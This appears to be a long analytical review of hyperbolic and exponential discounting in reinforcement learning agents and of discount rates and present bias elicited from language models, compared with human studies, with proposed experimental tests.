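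The researchers trained separate agents with hyperbolic discounting (k = 0.05 per period) and exponential discounting (γ = 0.99 or γ = 1) on runs of 10 or 30 periods. They scaled the investment returns to keep total growth comparable. With 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent met the early goal in 43.8% of runs, compared with 27.5% for γ = 0.99 and 22.8% for γ = 1. They interpreted this as impatience and preference reversal that an exponential agent fails to capture.

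A simpler explanation is that the hyperbolic agent discounted the late goal more heavily. With the early goal 15 periods away and the late goal 30 periods away, the late goal's weight is (1 + 0.05 × 15)/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = 0.7 times the early goal's. The late goal's 2,000 therefore counts as much as 1,400 at the date of the early goal. The table gives this number for all six agents, in order.

| Periods | Discounting | Late goal, in units of reward at the early date | Runs in which the agent met the early goal |
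|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | γ = 1 | 2,000 | 23.7% |
| 30 | γ = 1 | 2,000 | 22.8% |
| 10 | γ = 0.99 | 1,902 | 25.7% |
| 30 | γ = 0.99 | 1,720 | 27.5% |
| 10 | k = 0.05 | 1,667 | 28.3% |
| 30 | k = 0.05 | 1,400 | 43.8% |

The agent takes the early goal more often when the late goal counts for less. The standard errors are between one and three percentage points, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the pattern does not require hyperbolic discounting.

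No behaviour in this task could reveal a preference reversal. The agent can receive rewards on only two dates, so only the ratio between its discount weights on those dates matters. The hyperbolic agent's ratio is 0.7, and an exponential agent with γ of about 0.976 has the same ratio over 15 periods, so the two agents rank all policies in the same way. The researchers compared the hyperbolic agent only with more patient exponential ones.

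The result also isn't a reversal, because it is a difference between two agents rather than a change within one. To look for a static reversal, the researchers could have kept the goals 15 periods apart and moved both. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05, the ratio of the later goal's weight to the earlier goal's would be 0.57 with goals at periods 0 and 15, and 0.7 with goals at periods 15 and 30. For an exponential agent, the ratio would be the same in both cases. The comparison between 10 and 30 periods can't test for this, because it also triples the number of periods between the goals. By design, a fixed-start agent like this one can't make a dynamic reversal.

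The effect disappeared when the researchers trained agents to maximize the average of their worst 10% of outcomes. On the 30-period version, the hyperbolic agent met the early goal in 84% of runs and the undiscounted agent in 89%, with standard errors of six to eight points.

### Atari agents with a clock

The largest experiment in *Decoupling Time and Risk* compares two hyperbolic agents on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The baseline combines its ten learners with the same weights at every step, as in the method of Fedus and colleagues. The fixed-start agent also receives t, the number of steps since the start, as an input, and multiplies each learner's weight by γ^t, where γ is that learner's discount factor. This shifts weight towards the learners with higher discount factors as the game goes on.

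The fixed-start agent scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. Part of this improvement came from having the time as an input. When the baseline also received the time but kept its weights fixed, the fixed-start agent beat it in 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.73% and a median of 8.02%.

They also compared the fixed-start agent with two exponential agents:

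| Comparison agent | Games in which the fixed-start agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights, with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten learners, acting on the largest γ only | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

Neither exponential agent had a clock, so these two comparisons don't separate the effect of hyperbolic discounting from the effect of knowing the time.

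The researchers attribute the advantage over the clock-equipped baseline to time consistency. I'm less sure, because the two agents also differ a lot in patience. The method's lowest discount factor is γ = 0, and the learner that uses it counts only the immediate reward. With the reported settings (ten learners, k = 0.05 and a maximum γ of 0.999), this learner gets about a third of the total weight. A one-step wait then reduces a reward's value by about 35%, compared with about 5% under the true hyperbola. The baseline applies this penalty afresh at every step, while the fixed-start agent applies it only at the first. After that, the γ = 0 learner has no weight, and one more step of delay reduces the value by 3% or less.

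The baseline is therefore closer to a quasi-hyperbolic agent with strong present bias than to a hyperbolic one. How much this hurt its scores would depend on how often its actions affected the very next reward, which varies between games. Removing the γ = 0 learner from both agents and repeating the comparison could show the size of the effect.

Game scores don't show whether an agent reversed a preference. Abandoning plans partway through a game could have lowered the baseline's score, but so could steady impatience. The higher-scoring agent can't show a dynamic reversal, at least if it has learned its values accurately.

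### A test on deep agents

The corridor with a door would separate these possibilities. An experimenter would train the agent until its values settled, turn off random exploration, and record two things: what it does at the fork, and how large the reward behind the door has to be before it goes through. The predictions for exact hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 are:

| Agent | Value of the open corridor | Goes through the door if the reward behind it is above | Choice at the fork |
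|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, each learner assumes its own best action | 1.37 | 10.9 | 5 |
| Sliding, naive planner | 1.25 | 10 | 5 |
| Sliding, learners share the action the agent will take | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Fixed-start | 1.25 | 10 | 10 |

An exponential agent never accepts less than 10 behind the door. If it is patient enough to want the 10, it will take the 10 at the fork anyway, and if it isn't, it prefers the 5 from the start. If an agent accepted a reward of 9, for example, that would be good evidence that it expects to reverse its preference and would give up some reward to prevent it.

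The experimenter should also vary the distance to the fork, in case the agent has just learned to favour doors. If the fork is n steps away, the 5 is worth 5/(n + 2) at the start and the 10 is worth 10/(n + 5), which are equal at n = 1. With a reward of 10 behind the door, a sophisticated hyperbolic agent should therefore ignore the door when it is already at the fork, be indifferent one step before it, and go through from any further away. An exponential agent's ranking of the two rewards wouldn't depend on n.

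An experimenter should calculate the predictions for a real agent from its own learners and weights, because a small set of learners can approximate the intended hyperbola poorly, as in the Atari baseline. A deep network could also fail to distinguish the values of similar positions, so the experimenter would need to check that it had learned the two rewards and their delays correctly. They could do this by starting some runs in corridors that lead to only one of the rewards.

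Kurth-Nelson and Redish's voting learners passed a similar test without a deep network. The researchers also tried three other temporal-difference models of hyperbolic discounting, none of which learned to commit itself.

Nobody appears to have run the test on a deep reinforcement learning agent. Fedus and colleagues measured value estimates and game scores, and the later papers measured switching times, goals met and game scores. The arithmetic implies that a stationary hyperbolic agent should reverse its choice at the fork if it learns accurate values, but it is unknown whether a trained deep agent would do so, or whether it would commit itself beforehand.

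## Discount rates elicited from language models

Researchers estimate a language model's discount rate from its choices between payments on different dates. Their results seem to conflict. Models were less patient than people in the studies from 2023 and 2024, but more patient in some of the studies from 2026. The conflict comes partly from how researchers asked the question and partly from which people they compared the models with.

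### From choices to a rate

The researcher asks the model to choose between a fixed sum now and a larger sum X later, then repeats the question with other values of X. The same prompt can produce different answers because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. So the researcher asks each question many times and records how often the model chooses the later sum.

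Suppose a model takes the later sum over $100 now in 7 of 20 trials when X is $105 in a year, and in 13 of 20 when X is $107. Its indifference point, where it would take each option half the time, is about $106. Researchers often find this point by fitting a logistic curve,

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bX))),

which equals one half at X = −a/b. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses this method to find, for each delay, the future sum that a model values as much as $1,000 now.

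An indifference point at one delay gives a discount rate but not the shape of the discount curve. Indifference between $100 now and $106 in one year fits both an exponential chooser with γ = 0.943 per year and a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.06 per year. A researcher needs indifference points at several delays to tell the two apart.

Models also tend to favour whichever option comes first, so researchers swap the order in half the trials. If a model picks the first option regardless of content in 20% of trials, it will choose the later reward in between 10% and 90% of all trials, but the point at which it chooses each reward half the time doesn't change.

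The logistic curve assumes that improving an offer never makes a model less likely to choose it, but models sometimes violate this assumption. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models whether a user should accept money for waiting. Some models turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and some became suddenly less likely to accept when the offer was exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Several did not show the expected steady rise in choices of the later sum, and steering them towards sadness did not reliably restore it. A curve fitted to such choices still gives an indifference point, so that number means little without a measure of how well the curve fits.

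Showing the model a whole list of choices and asking where it would switch takes fewer queries. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight questions about sums of around 20 cents and told them to return only the number of the question where they first chose the later payment. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied so much that the researchers compared them to random number generators. The format may partly explain the scatter, since the model has to make eight comparisons and report a position without writing anything down. The sums are also too coarse to measure a patient chooser's discount rate. Someone indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks would, at a constant rate, need $195 in a year to give up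 $100 now.

Researchers report discount rates per day or per year and use different formulas, so I convert them all to a one-year equivalent, which is the sum in a year that the chooser values as much as $100 now. An annual discount rate r gives $100 × (1 + r), or $100 × e^r if interest compounds continuously. A hyperbolic discount rate of k per day gives $100 × (1 + 365k).

### Whose choice is it?

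We can ask a language model which of several payments on different dates it would choose for itself, which it would choose for a user, or which some person would choose. We can check its prediction of a person's choice against what real people choose, and its choice for a user against what that user wants. When the model chooses for itself, we can check its answer only against its other answers, and it is unclear what it would do with the money.

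Many prompts don't make clear whose preferences the model should report. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, told models that they were given two monetary options and had to choose one, without saying who the model was or what the money was for. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told models to assume they were survey participants, but didn't specify which person to simulate. These models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh replaced the model's first reply with one they had written, in which it agreed to take part, before asking their questions. This produces an answer every time, but each answer depends on the model appearing to have already accepted the role.

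Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) are clearer in *EconEvals*. They tell the model in the prompt that it is choosing for a user, but they give no information about the user, so the model has to guess how much the user needs the money now.

Mazyaki and colleagues told language models to answer as an AI, a human, a man, a woman, a finance minister, or a resident of Iran, the USA or Europe. Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded well to instructions to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Both made patient choices when answering as an AI or a finance minister, and took earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster. The place of residence made no difference. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply even when told to be future-oriented.

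Ross and colleagues compared role-play with advice, but only for gambles. GPT-4 became less loss averse when it played either a teenager or a senior citizen. When giving advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers.

Rewording a request from the third person to the first can change the result, even when the beneficiary stays the same. Cedro and colleagues used a baseline prompt in which the model was an assistant deciding for "the user". In another version, the user wrote in the first person and asked for help with the decision. The table shows the payment at which each model accepted an extra hour's wait for an appointment.

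| Model | Deciding for "the user" | User asks in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |

The price fell by more than a third for three models, more than doubled for two and hardly changed for Llama. No single correction would convert the answers to one wording into answers to the other.

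### The early studies

Goli and Singh tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose between 1,000 tokens (an invented currency) in one month and a larger number of tokens one to 36 months after that. Because neither payment was immediate, present bias could not affect the estimates. The researchers set the larger payment using annual interest rates from 5% to 200%, so for a 12-month gap it ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. They tested 63 combinations of gap and interest rate in each of 22 languages, with 100 samples per combination for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4.

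GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed between interest rates of 5% and 200%. The length of the gap between the payments did affect its choices. Goli and Singh call its preferences lexicographic, meaning that the amounts matter only when the dates are the same. GPT-3.5 did respond to the amounts when both payments came at the same time, but a strictly lexicographic chooser would never take the later payment, so the label is only approximate. No discount rate can describe choices that hardly depend on the interest rate.

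GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, although it took the later payment only 16% of the time. To estimate its annual discount rate, δ, Goli and Singh valued a payment r that arrives in t years at V = r/(1 + δ)^t and assumed that

P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ)),

where a higher μ means noisier choices.

The researchers pooled the languages into two groups, because some economists have argued that people save more if their language doesn't require a future tense. For languages that mark the future weakly, such as German and Mandarin, the 95% confidence interval for δ was 1.72 to 1.95. For the others, such as English and Russian, it was 1.95 to 2.21. A δ of 2 means that $100 now is worth as much as $300 in a year, which is an interest rate of 200%. That was the highest rate they offered, so these estimates are at the edge of what the experiment could measure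 and depend heavily on the formula.

GPT-4 became more patient when prompted to think step by step and explain its decision. It took the later payment 34.5% of the time, and the intervals for δ fell to 1.21–1.37 and 1.30–1.47. The difference between the language groups was in the same direction as before, but the intervals overlapped. The ranking of individual languages also changed a lot with the model and the prompt, so I don't put much weight on the language result.

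Ross and colleagues offered nine models a choice between $1,000 later and a sum from $0 to $1,000 now. The delays ran from one month to 50 years, which gave 217 settings, and they sampled each setting 100 times. Their competence test required a model to prefer some money to none and to value the $1,000 less the longer it was delayed. Six models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 sometimes preferred $0 now to $1,000 later. The smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B did not value the $1,000 steadily less as the delay grew.

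Ross and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the indifference points of the three remaining models. The fit was very good for GPT-4 (R² = 0.99) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.97) but poor for Gemini 1.0 Pro (0.57). All three discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment by Rachlin and colleagues whose design the researchers had copied. The prompt asked for a reason only after the answer, so the models couldn't use written reasoning to decide. This may have made them less patient, if they responded to reasoning as Goli and Singh's GPT-4 did.

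### Choosing for a user

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose between $100 now and an amount X after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, X ran from $101 to $120 in steps of $1. The researchers presented each of the 240 offers across the four delays 20 times, flipping the order of the options in half the trials, so each model made 4,800 choices. They prompted the models to think through each decision and explain it.

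The study compared each model's choices with those of a perfectly consistent chooser, who would take $100 now when X is below some threshold and wait when X is above it. It then picked the interest rate at which the two sets of choices disagreed least. The reliability score is one minus the average share of choices that still disagree at that rate. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, not 0.

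The table shows the one-year results for ten of the models. The conversion assumes continuous compounding, which changes the sums by less than $1.

| Model | Annual rate | One-year equivalent | Choices that disagree with the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9% | $110 | 19% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | $106 | 11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | $106 | 6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.1% | $105 | 5% |
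| GPT-4o | 5.7% | $106 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3% | $103 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | $105 | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.3% | $108 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | $105 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12.0% | $113 | 11% |

The newer Claude models were more patient and much more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But newer models aren't always more patient, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest in the study, had the highest discount rate of all 16. The rates also differ between delays, which is relevant to present bias.

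A high reliability score doesn't show that a model understood the question, since a model that always took the $100 would be perfectly reliable. Fish and colleagues therefore ran a competence test in which the user wanted decisions consistent with a stated interest rate between 1% and 20%. The offers were close to the indifference point for that rate, so the model had to calculate fairly precisely. The 15 models they tested were right in at least 94% of cases. (They couldn't test Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had withdrawn.) Since these models can apply a stated discount rate, poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain most of their choices when the user doesn't state one.

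The researchers also gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the test on six models. Differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the estimated rates. The names had no significant effect overall, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview responded differently to male and female names. However, a name gives the model little information about the user's finances.

The user's finances seem to affect the answer. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation was that the user might need cash for an emergency, that the later payment might never come, and that $5 was not worth a month of waiting and keeping track. It called the immediate payment the defensive choice because it had no information about the user's savings. If this explanation reflects how the model decided, the measured rate combines time preference with risk, inconvenience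 and a guess about the user.

The one-year questions can't measure a rate above about 20% because the offers stopped at $120, but this limit doesn't explain why the models look patient. A model with a one-year equivalent of $200 would have taken the $100 every time, while these models mostly waited once the offer was well above the sums in the table. They also saw only one offer at a time, so they couldn't infer a reasonable rate from the range of offers.

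### The price of an hour's wait

Some studies of "time preference" measure something other than discounting. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked language models how much a user should receive for waiting an extra hour at an appointment. Someone who didn't discount the future at all would still want payment, because they would lose an hour they could have spent elsewhere. The result is a price for time, which can't be converted into a discount rate.

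He and colleagues varied only the user's country, covering all 193 members of the United Nations. They offered 49 sums between $1 and $25, asked each question five times, and used three wordings of the prompt. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 3.

All five models priced an hour highest, on average, for users in Europe. The average across models was $12.20 in Europe and $7.50 in Africa. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative gap, with $6.30 in Europe and $1.10 in Africa. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income explained more than 80% of the variation in price, while a measure of how patient its people are explained less than 30%. These two models seem to be estimating what an hour of work would earn. The other models' prices were less stable. For example, Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of $25 for every country with one of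 the three wordings.

The study shows that recent models can adjust a choice about time to the user's country, which Mazyaki and colleagues did not find for payments. But the two studies used different models and different tasks, so newer models may not adjust a discount rate by country.

### Comparing the rates

The next table gives the discount rates in the same unit. The human figures for dollars come from Shelley, and those for Danish kroner come from Harrison, Lau and Williams and from Andersen and colleagues, all of whom Goli and Singh cite. The Kirby figures for models come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which doesn't specify the Gemini and Claude versions in its results. Ross and colleagues show their values of k only in a graph, so they aren't in the table.

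| Who chose | Task | One-year equivalent of $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| People | Shelley, dollars | $104–$130 |
| People | Danish studies, kroner | $125 and $128 |
| People | Kirby questionnaire, controls | $575 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | survey participant, tokens, answer only | $272–$321 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | survey participant, tokens, with reasoning | $221–$247 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | survey participant, dollars in English | $219 |
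| GPT-4 (2023) | survey participant, kroner in Danish | $229 |
| Qwen3-4B | Kirby questionnaire | $191 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | Kirby questionnaire | $158 |
| 16 models, 2024–2025 | for a user, $100 now or X in a year | $103–$113 |

Whether these models count as patient or impatient depends on which people we compare them with, because the human figures differ from one another by more than most of the model figures do. GPT-4, at $219, is much less patient than the people in the dollar and kroner studies, with whom Goli and Singh compared it, but much more patient than the Kirby controls. Qwen3-8B, at $158, is also more patient than the Kirby controls and less patient than the Danes.

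The discount rate estimated from the Kirby questionnaire is probably too high. People tend to discount small sums, like those in the questionnaire, more steeply than large ones, and any present bias would also raise the estimate.

The one-year equivalent also depends on the discount curve, because the questionnaire's longest delay is about six months. For someone who is indifferent between $34 today and $50 in 30 days, $100 now is worth as much as about $673 in a year if they discount hyperbolically, or about $10,900 if they discount exponentially. The conversion is much more reliable for the 16 models in the last row, since their choices include a delay of exactly one year.

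The choice of human baseline can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap between GPT-4's $219 and the later models' $103–$113 doesn't involve human data. That gap could come from the prompt or from the models.

The prompt clearly has some effect, since asking GPT-4 to reason lowered its one-year equivalent from around $300 to around $235. That is a large change, but only about a third of the distance to the later models. Fish and colleagues and Mazyaki and colleagues both used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results can be compared directly. The model chose fairly consistently when it was given one offer at a time and explained its choice for a user, but its answers were scattered when it had to name a switching point in a list. Whether a model appears to have a stable discount rate can therefore depend on the procedure used to elicit it.

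The models have changed too. With the same prompt, Claude's one-year equivalent fell from $110 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $105 for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Gemini's rose. Claude's change is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The large difference is therefore between the models of 2023 and those of late 2024, and the prompt also changed between those dates.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 answered one of six such questions as most people do, and Claude 3 Opus answered four. If discounting followed the same trend, newer models' discount rates should be closer to people's, but the figures for people vary so widely that it is hard to say what that would look like.

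A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the same recent models both prompts, one casting them as survey participants who answer without explanation and the other as assistants who explain a choice for a user. The offers would need to range from $101 to at least $600 in a year. If the models chose to wait for about $105 under both prompts, the change since 2023 would be mostly in the models. If they chose to wait only for $200 or more as survey participants, the later studies would mainly have measured what models recommend as sensible.

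## Present bias in language models' dated choices

Someone who wants at least $1,600 in a year in exchange for $1,000 now is impatient, but isn't necessarily present-biased. Present bias depends on how the discount rate changes with delay, so a single choice between money now and money in a year can't reveal it.

Three hypothetical choosers all value $1,600 in 12 months as much as $1,000 now. For each chooser, the table gives the sums at other delays that would be worth as much to them as $1,000 now, and the sum in month 61 that would be worth as much to them as $1,000 in month 60.

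| Chooser | In 1 month | In 12 months | In 60 months | In month 61, against $1,000 in month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9616 per month | $1,040 | $1,600 | $10,486 | $1,040 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per month | $1,050 | $1,600 | $4,000 | $1,013 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9906 per month | $1,442 | $1,600 | $2,518 | $1,009 |

With continuous compounding, the hyperbolic chooser's sums imply discount rates of 4.9% per month over one month, 3.9% over 12 months and 2.3% over 60 months. This falling rate produces a static reversal. To the hyperbolic chooser, $1,030 in one month is worth $981 today, so they take $1,000 now instead. If the $1,000 is due in month 60 and the $1,030 in month 61, the two are worth $250 and $254 today, so they choose the $1,030. They switch to the later payment once the $1,000 is more than about 13 months away. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches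 as soon as neither payment is immediate. The exponential chooser refuses the $1,030 at every date and has no present bias.

Some studies of language models use "present bias" to mean plain impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes an "effectively infinite" present bias in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that chose $31 today over $620 in seven days. That choice is extremely impatient, but a test for present bias would also have to offer, say, $31 in 30 days or $620 in 37 days. If Qwen3-4B still chose the $31, it would be favouring the earlier payment whatever the date. Mazyaki and colleagues likewise compare two models' choices of earlier payments in a disaster scenario to human present bias, but the question they print offers payments in one week and in four weeks, so neither is immediate.

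### GPT-4o's discount curve

*Utility Engineering* examines the shape of the discount curve. The models chose between $1,000 now and a sum 0.5 to 30 times as large after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers calculated the weight a model gave to a later reward by dividing $1,000 by the delayed sum the model valued equally. They then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to these weights.

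The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, and the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went with better hyperbolic fits and worse exponential ones. More capable models may fit the hyperbola better because their answers are less noisy, but less noise probably wouldn't make the exponential fits worse, so the shape of the curve seems to change as well. The researchers excluded models without consistent discount curves from the main analysis, so the trend may not hold for all models.

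If a single function d(t) governs all of GPT-4o's choices, a hyperbola implies that it would make static reversals. The experiment didn't test for these reversals, because every question offered $1,000 now, so the delay until the later payment always equaled the gap between the two payments. The curve could flatten because GPT-4o discounts less for a month's wait when that month is far away, which would imply present bias, or because it discounts long gaps less per month than short ones, regardless of when they start.

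A chooser could instead multiply the later payment by 1/(1 + 0.05g), where g is the gap in months between the two payments, and ignore the date of the earlier one. Like the hyperbolic chooser, they value $1,050 in one month, $1,600 in 12 months and $4,000 in 60 months as much as $1,000 now. But they also need $1,050 in month 61 to give up $1,000 in month 60, so they refuse the $1,030 at every date. They have no present bias, even though a hyperbola perfectly fits the amounts they value as much as $1,000 now.

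This chooser is also inconsistent about how much they want for waiting a year. They accept $1,600 if they decide about the whole year at once, but if they decide one month at a time, they want 5% more each month, which compounds to $1,796. Researchers call this subadditive discounting. An arithmetic error, such as adding interest without compounding it, could produce the same curve.

The studies by Fish and colleagues and Ross and colleagues have the same limitation, because the earlier payment was always immediate.

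*Utility Engineering* also argues that hyperbolic discounting in larger models is highly significant because it implies that they "place considerable weight on future value". This argument has some merit if we compare exponential and hyperbolic choosers who discount the first month equally. If both want $1,050 after one month, the exponential chooser wants $18,679 after 60 months, while the hyperbolic chooser wants only $4,000.

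But the weight also depends on how steep the curve is:

| Discounting | Weight on a reward 60 months away |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per month | 1.6% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per month | 25% |
| Exponential, 1% interest per month | 55% |

The exponential chooser in the table gives more weight to the future than the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 at every delay up to about 22 years, and the experiment covered only five years. A hyperbola always overtakes an exponential eventually, but possibly only at delays far longer than any the researchers asked about. Evidence that a model gives weight to the future would have to come from the later sums, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine.

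### Estimating β from two answers

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated β and δ directly. They gave 14 questions from an international survey to five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They ran each model 100 times and compared its median answers with those of people in 53 countries.

Two of the questions determine the estimates. One asks for the sum X in one year that is as attractive as $100 now, and the other asks for the sum Y in ten years. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting,

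100 = βδX and 100 = βδ^10 Y,

so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The formula calculates the discount rate from the nine years between the two later payments and assumes that the same rate applies in the first year. It attributes any difference in the first year to β. The next table shows the results for four pairs of answers.

| Answers for one year and ten years | δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| $200 and $1,000 (medians across the countries and models together) | 0.84 | 0.60 |
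| $110 and $259 (10% compound interest) | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| $105 and $259 (medians across the seven models) | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| $100 and $310 (lowest one-year and highest ten-year model medians) | 0.88 | 1.13 |

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok found that the models generally had a higher β and δ than almost all the countries, meaning less present bias and more patience. The medians support this, since the models asked for much less money than people did. The models' median ten-year answer, $259, is what $100 grows to at 10% compound interest, so some of them may simply have applied an interest rate.

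The study's estimates of δ above 1 for o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek are less convincing. Under its formula, δ is above 1 only if a model asks for more money after one year than after ten. But the models' median answers were between $100 and $110 for one year and between $150 and $310 for ten years, and any pair of answers in these ranges gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97. The median δ across runs could still be above 1, but only if a model asked for more after one year than after ten in at least about half of its runs. An error in the analysis seems more likely.

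The β of 1.13 for Gemini fits the published ranges only if Gemini answered about $100 for one year and about $300 for ten years, which would mean no interest in the first year and about 13% a year afterwards. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok interpret this β as a sign that Gemini overweights the future and lacks reasoning skill. However, the instructions said that no calculation was needed, and a model could have answered $100 by repeating the number in the question. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the one-year answer. If the ten-year answer is $310, raising the one-year answer from $100 to $105 lowers β from 1.13 to 1.07, and raising it to $110 lowers β to 1.02.

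Two equations with two unknowns almost always have an exact solution, so a poor fit can't show that quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the wrong model. A third delay would provide a check. A question with no immediate payment would be even more useful, because both of these questions offer $100 now, and answers from a subadditive chooser with no present bias would still give a β below 1.

### Present bias in people

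People are the usual standard of comparison, but whether they show present bias seems to depend on the reward and on how the researcher asks. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combines 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In these experiments, participants divided a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the part they allocated to the later date earned interest. By varying the dates and interest rates, researchers can jointly estimate β, δ and how much participants prefer to spread rewards out.

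The average β was 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort, where people decided when to do tedious tasks. Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, which suggests that some results without present bias went unreported. Three methods of correcting for this gave an average β of 0.99 to 1.00 for money, which is essentially no present bias, and 0.90 to 0.99 for effort, depending on the method.

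One explanation for the money result is that people can borrow and save outside the experiment. Someone who does this should take the later payment whenever waiting earns more than the market interest rate, however much they want to spend money today. By this account, people could be present-biased and show it in experiments with food but not in experiments with money.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, tested this with 697 high school students in Guiyang, China. In week one, the students divided rewards between week two and week five. In week two, they made the same decisions again, with the earlier reward now available that day. The researchers estimated a β of 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. The change in behaviour was smaller than these estimates might suggest. At the median, students took 4% more money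 and 2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day.

These students were relatively poor and may have had little opportunity to borrow or save. Cheung and colleagues list five other studies that found present bias for money in developing countries. They also cite a study of low-income Guatemalans who were impatient for money but not present-biased, so low income doesn't always come with present bias.

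The way researchers pay participants might also hide present bias. Most experiments carry out only one randomly chosen decision, so even an "immediate" reward is uncertain. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) had workers divide counting tasks between two weeks, once two days before the first workday and again on that day. β was 0.58 when workers knew their workday decision would count, but 1.01 when each decision had a 10% chance of counting. However, Cheung and colleagues also carried out one random decision and found strong present bias, so uncertainty can't explain every null result.

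| Study | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, corrected averages | money | 0.99–1.00 |
| Imai and colleagues, corrected averages | effort | 0.90–0.99 |
| Cheung and colleagues | money | 0.65 |
| Cheung and colleagues | food | 0.69 and 0.71 |
| Reddinger, decision certain to count | effort | 0.58 |
| Reddinger, 10% chance of counting | effort | 1.01 |

All the language model studies described above use money as the reward, and the human evidence is most divided for money. A model with a β of 1 for money would match the average in the meta-analysis, and one with a β of 0.65 would match the students in Guiyang, so neither result alone would show that the model was more or less present-biased than people in general.

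### Questions that would identify present bias

To find a static present bias, a researcher has to ask about the same choice with and without a front-end delay. Reddinger describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma that did this with hypothetical money. When offered $50 immediately or $55 in four weeks, 82% of people took the $50, but only 37% did when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks.

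For a language model, the researcher should also vary the sums to find the point of indifference at each date. Testing several front-end delays would help separate hyperbolic from quasi-hyperbolic discounting. To check for subadditive discounting, the researcher could ask about a two-year wait as a whole and about each of the two years separately.

The payments would be hypothetical, but this may not matter much. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports that people's time preferences don't depend on whether the choices are paid. The paper also warns that β can't be estimated accurately without a truly immediate option. Goli and Singh's study had no such option, and neither did the question that Mazyaki and colleagues print. Fish and colleagues and *Utility Engineering* used only choices with an immediate option. Combining results from different studies wouldn't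 make up for the missing choices, because the prompts differ too.

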